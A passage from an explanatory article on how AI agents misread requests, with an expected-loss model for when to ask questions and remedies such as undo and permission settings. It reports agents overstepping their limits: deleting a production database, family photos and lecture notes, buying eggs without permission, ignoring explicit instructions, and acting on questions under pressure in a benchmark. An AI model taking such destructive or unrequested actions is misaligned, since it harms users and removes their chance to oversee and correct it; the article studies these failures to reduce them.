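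| Literal robot | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The pedagogic robot does best with people who are teaching and worst with people who are not. In this example, it is the better choice only if more than 60 per cent of people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the worst combination is always a pedagogic robot with a literal person, provided that both parties share the same payoff. The proof has three steps:

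1. With a pedagogic person, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, because it is designed for that person.
2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because the teaching is meant for that robot.
3. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because it is designed for that person.

They then tested the idea on records of 60 people moving around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. A simulated robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did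 no better than the literal one even when people were trying to teach.

Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, so a robot that expects everyone to teach performs worse. But having the robot estimate how much each person was teaching didn't help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can still be worse at inferring what they want.

The proof compares two mistaken assumptions, so it doesn't show that a literal reading is always best. For example, a literal reading of the patrol cars on Interstate 280 would have been wrong.

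## What does a misreading cost when an AI acts on it?

An AI system that rarely misreads people can do more damage than one that often does, if people let it take more actions before they check its work. A person can ignore a chatbot's answer if it misunderstood the question, but an AI agent with access to their files may delete the wrong folder before they look at the screen.

The expected loss from one request is

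expected loss = P(misreading) × P(nobody notices in time) × damage

The middle factor is the chance that nobody catches a misreading early enough to prevent the damage.

Suppose one agent misreads 10 per cent of requests and takes one action on each request. Another misreads only 2 per cent but takes 50 actions on each, and nobody reviews them. If every action based on a misreading does one unit of harm, the expected harm per request is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 for the first agent and 0.02 × 1 × 50 = 1.0 for the second, which is ten times as much.

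This example assumes that nobody catches a misreading in time, that a misread request makes all 50 actions wrong, and that the losses simply add up. If someone stopped the busier agent after five wrong actions on average, the two agents would have the same average loss per request. The example also compares single requests. If the simpler agent needs 50 requests to do the same work, it loses 5 units on average, more than the busier agent. But the simpler agent makes its mistakes one at a time, so the person can clear up a misunderstanding after the first, while the busier agent usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 50 units at once.

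### Failures in delegated work

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for complaints about how agents had handled a task. The model flagged 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. In a test sample, about 95 per cent of the failures it flagged were real, but it missed about a third of the real failures.

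Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 863 cases, did work outside the task in 498, and took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking in 276. Not all of these are misreadings, since an agent can understand an instruction and still break it. The counts also don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many requests went well.

Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 to 21 per cent of complaints, while a growing share concerned agents that wasted resources or kept running without making progress. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so people give them larger tasks. If so, users are moving from agents like the simpler one in the example to agents like the busier one.

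*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy from November, has more evidence on whether people can step in. It covers 695 incidents from two public databases and classes each as low autonomy if a person was involved in each step, or high autonomy if the system had mostly worked alone. It identifies 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could involve several. These five kinds are the most relevant to expected loss.

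| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| The system went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Someone tried to regain control and failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
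| Nobody could undo the harm or put it right | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

The systems overstepped in the same share of incidents at both levels, but people far more often lacked time to intervene when the system worked alone. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the databases contain only failures that became public. The definitions also explain part of the contrast, since a person who takes part in every step has more chances to intervene.

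### Noticing too late

A user can notice a misreading quickly and still be too late to prevent the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 76 of them, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it did too much, for example by deleting all of a project's code when the user wanted to remove only the files the agent had created.

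Where the reports included these details, 83 per cent of users had noticed the harm immediately, but 40 per cent of cases involved a permanent loss. The 83 per cent figure is probably too high for failures in general, because people don't report harm they never notice.

The most serious failures may also be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to each rate five of 23 categories of failure. Across the categories, higher severity ratings tended to go with lower ratings for ease of noticing, with a correlation of −0.61. These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

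If more harmful misreadings are more likely to go unnoticed, multiplying averages underestimates the loss. Suppose half of all misreadings would do 1 unit of damage and go unnoticed 20 per cent of the time, while the other half would do 9 units and go unnoticed 80 per cent of the time. The average damage is 5 units and the average chance of missing a misreading is 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 2.5 units per misreading, but the correct figure is ½ × 0.2 × 1 + ½ × 0.8 × 9 = 3.7.

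*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives several reasons why people miss errors. Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and after many requests for approval they stop looking closely. They also get less practice at the work they hand over, so they become worse at judging whether the agent has done it properly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this last problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

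This August 2026 position paper draws on earlier research, so it explains why oversight might fail but doesn't measure how often it fails. One of its proposals would measure this by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the overseer misses.

People might instead get better at noticing failures with experience. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than did people who only considered it plausible. But this may be because people who missed a failure didn't know they had experienced one.

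### Photographs, lecture notes and eggs

In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua, the agent asked for permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. It then deleted a folder containing about 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were more than 15,000 photographs and that they bypassed the computer's Trash folder. Davidov later recovered them through iCloud with Apple's help, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*.

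Davidov's screenshot of the agent's message, which Futurism quotes, is the closest thing to a primary record. According to the message, a script ran a deletion command on a folder that the agent thought was empty. Wang and colleagues cite the case as a misread request, but the screenshot suggests that the agent made a mistake in carrying the request out. Davidov's approval didn't prevent the mistake because the description he approved didn't match what the command would delete.

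Wang and colleagues describe a clearer example of misread intent. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that can use websites, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen with his card for about $31. A chatbot that misread the request the same way could only have recommended a shop.

In November 2026, University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber pages and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) explains that the files were recoverable only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions out of Claude's reach. A copy that the agent couldn't delete also saved the photographs.

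### Taking a question as permission

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents would treat a question, a request for a draft or a list of options as permission to act. This was one of 16 kinds of risk in its set of simulated tasks. Each of 12 models faced the 67 scenarios for this risk twice, once with instructions that emphasised trust and once with instructions that emphasised caution. Another language model played a user who put pressure on the agent for up to four turns.

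On average, the agents acted unsafely in 42.8 per cent of these runs, according to one of the four language models that judged them. Rates ranged from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85.8 per cent for Doubao-Seed-1.6. Newer versions were not always safer. The rate fell from 77 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 21 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose from 42 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

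These figures partly measure how easily pressure leads an agent to break its rules, so they don't show how often agents misread ordinary requests. In one scenario, the simulated user asked which old files could be removed to free up space, then told the agent to remove a batch directly and not to get stuck confirming each item. Gemini 2.5 Flash deleted the files, and the researchers counted this as misreading a request for a list. The agent broke a rule against deleting files without explicit confirmation, but someone reading the conversation could fairly conclude that the user had asked for the deletion.

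The judgements are also uncertain. People labelled 160 runs from across the whole test, and their labels matched the main AI judge's 78 per cent of the time.

### When should an agent ask?

An agent should ask a question if the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of interrupting the person. Let *p* be the chance of a misreading if the agent doesn't ask, and *p′* the chance that remains after an answer. Let *u* be the chance that nobody notices in time, *D* the damage and *c* the cost of the interruption. Acting straight away has an expected loss of *p* × *u* × *D*, and asking first has one of *p′* × *u* × *D* + *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

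(*p* − *p′*) × *u* × *D* > *c*

If the answer would remove all doubt, *p′* is zero, and the agent should ask whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(*uD*).

Suppose an interruption costs one minute of the person's time, and the agent is about to either rename some files or delete them permanently.

| Action | Chance nobody notices in time | Damage | Ask if the chance of a misreading is above |
|---|---|---|---|
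| Rename | 25% | 20 minutes | 20% |
| Delete permanently | 100% | 1,000 minutes | 0.1% |

An agent with a 2 per cent chance of having misread the request should rename the files without asking, since the expected loss is only 0.1 minutes. It should ask before deleting them, because the expected loss is then 20 minutes.

A misreading does more harm when the AI's action is irreversible, because nobody can repair the damage even if they notice the mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between exchanges where the user can still reject and correct the agent's action and exchanges that end when the agent acts.

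Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule of this kind on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The agent estimated how much each possible question would improve its final choice, then asked the best one only if the improvement outweighed the interruption. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. One alternative was to ask whenever confidence fell below a fixed level, but this ignores the stakes, so no single level would be right for both actions in the table above.

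The rule depends on the agent's estimate of *p*. Models often fail to notice that a request is ambiguous, so an agent may put *p* near zero and not ask. For a permanent deletion, the threshold is so low that asking every time would usually be safer than relying on the estimate.

### What if people stop reading the questions?

Asking more often can make each question less useful, because a question prevents a loss only if the person reads it properly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure more than trust.

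Suppose an agent has 100 actions to take, 5 permanent deletions and 95 renamings, with the expected losses above. If the agent asks no questions, the total expected loss is 5 × 20 + 95 × 0.1 = 109.5 minutes. Suppose also that people read 90 per cent of the questions properly when there are five, but only 30 per cent when there are a hundred.

| What the agent asks about | Loss avoided | Time spent on questions | Net gain |
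|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 deletions | 90 minutes | 5 minutes | 85 minutes |
| All 100 actions | 33 minutes | 100 minutes | −67 minutes |

Even if clicking through the prompts took no time, asking about everything would prevent little more than a third as much loss. The reading rates are invented, but the objection holds whenever extra questions distract people from the important ones, and it supports asking fewer questions rather than none. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) takes this approach by giving agents a limited allowance for interruptions and having questions use up more of it when their answers are unlikely to help.

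So far, users complain more about agents that ask too little than about agents that ask too much. Mittal and colleagues found 81 complaints about unnecessary questions, less than a third as many as they found about major steps taken without asking. Survey respondents also rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious failures. However, many tools let people turn off requests for approval, so the people they annoy most may no longer see them.

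The content of a question also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a careful reader may not know which files the command would affect.

### Plans, undo and explicit permission

Because the three factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the expected loss. Confirming a plan and agreeing on explicit signals mainly reduce the chance of acting on a misreading. Making actions reversible reduces the damage and gives people more time to notice the mistake.

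Confirming a plan takes one question instead of dozens, and it can reveal a misunderstood goal before the agent acts. Mittal and colleagues recommend showing users a trial run of the whole task when a request is vague or important. But a plan protects people only if the agent follows it. In 763 of the failures they collected, the agent departed from the expected course of action, which was often a plan the user had already seen.

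If an agent's actions are reversible, a mistake can be undone even when no one spotted it beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of its own commands. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect, and the agents detected and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so the agents left them in place for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual, 99 per cent of the time, and needed less input from users.

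As the three exceptions illustrate, an agent can recognise a side effect it didn't expect, but if it has misread the request, the wrong result will look right to it, so the user still has to check. A file system also can't undo some actions, such as leaking a password or, in one of Wang and colleagues' cases, removing a stranger from a waiting list.

Explicit signals can settle whether a person wants advice or action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing whose agents have three settings. On "assist", an agent can only answer questions and propose changes. On "approve", it can edit the user's project files but needs permission to change files elsewhere or submit a job. On "autopilot", it acts without asking. These settings are conventions that the designers fixed in advance, so the agent doesn't have to infer from the wording of each request whether it may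 act. A similar setting for purchases would have stopped Operator from buying the eggs without permission.

A more flexible version lets users write their own rules about spending, sending and deleting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies this approach with people who aren't software professionals, and cites a warning that permission given in advance may not suit a later situation. Permission also doesn't convey a goal, and *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required.

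These signals are much more reliable when software enforces them. Jia and colleagues found that reminding agents about their limits reduced unsafe behaviour in most models, but the model still has to interpret the reminder. In 56 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent failed to follow the user's instructions. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of the text available to the model during a long session.

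Reversibility is probably the best of the three remedies to start with, because it can still help after both the person and the agent have missed a misunderstanding. It also removes the need for many questions, since an agent that works on recoverable copies can ask permission only before payments, messages and permanent deletions. In most tasks, these requests are few enough for someone to read properly.
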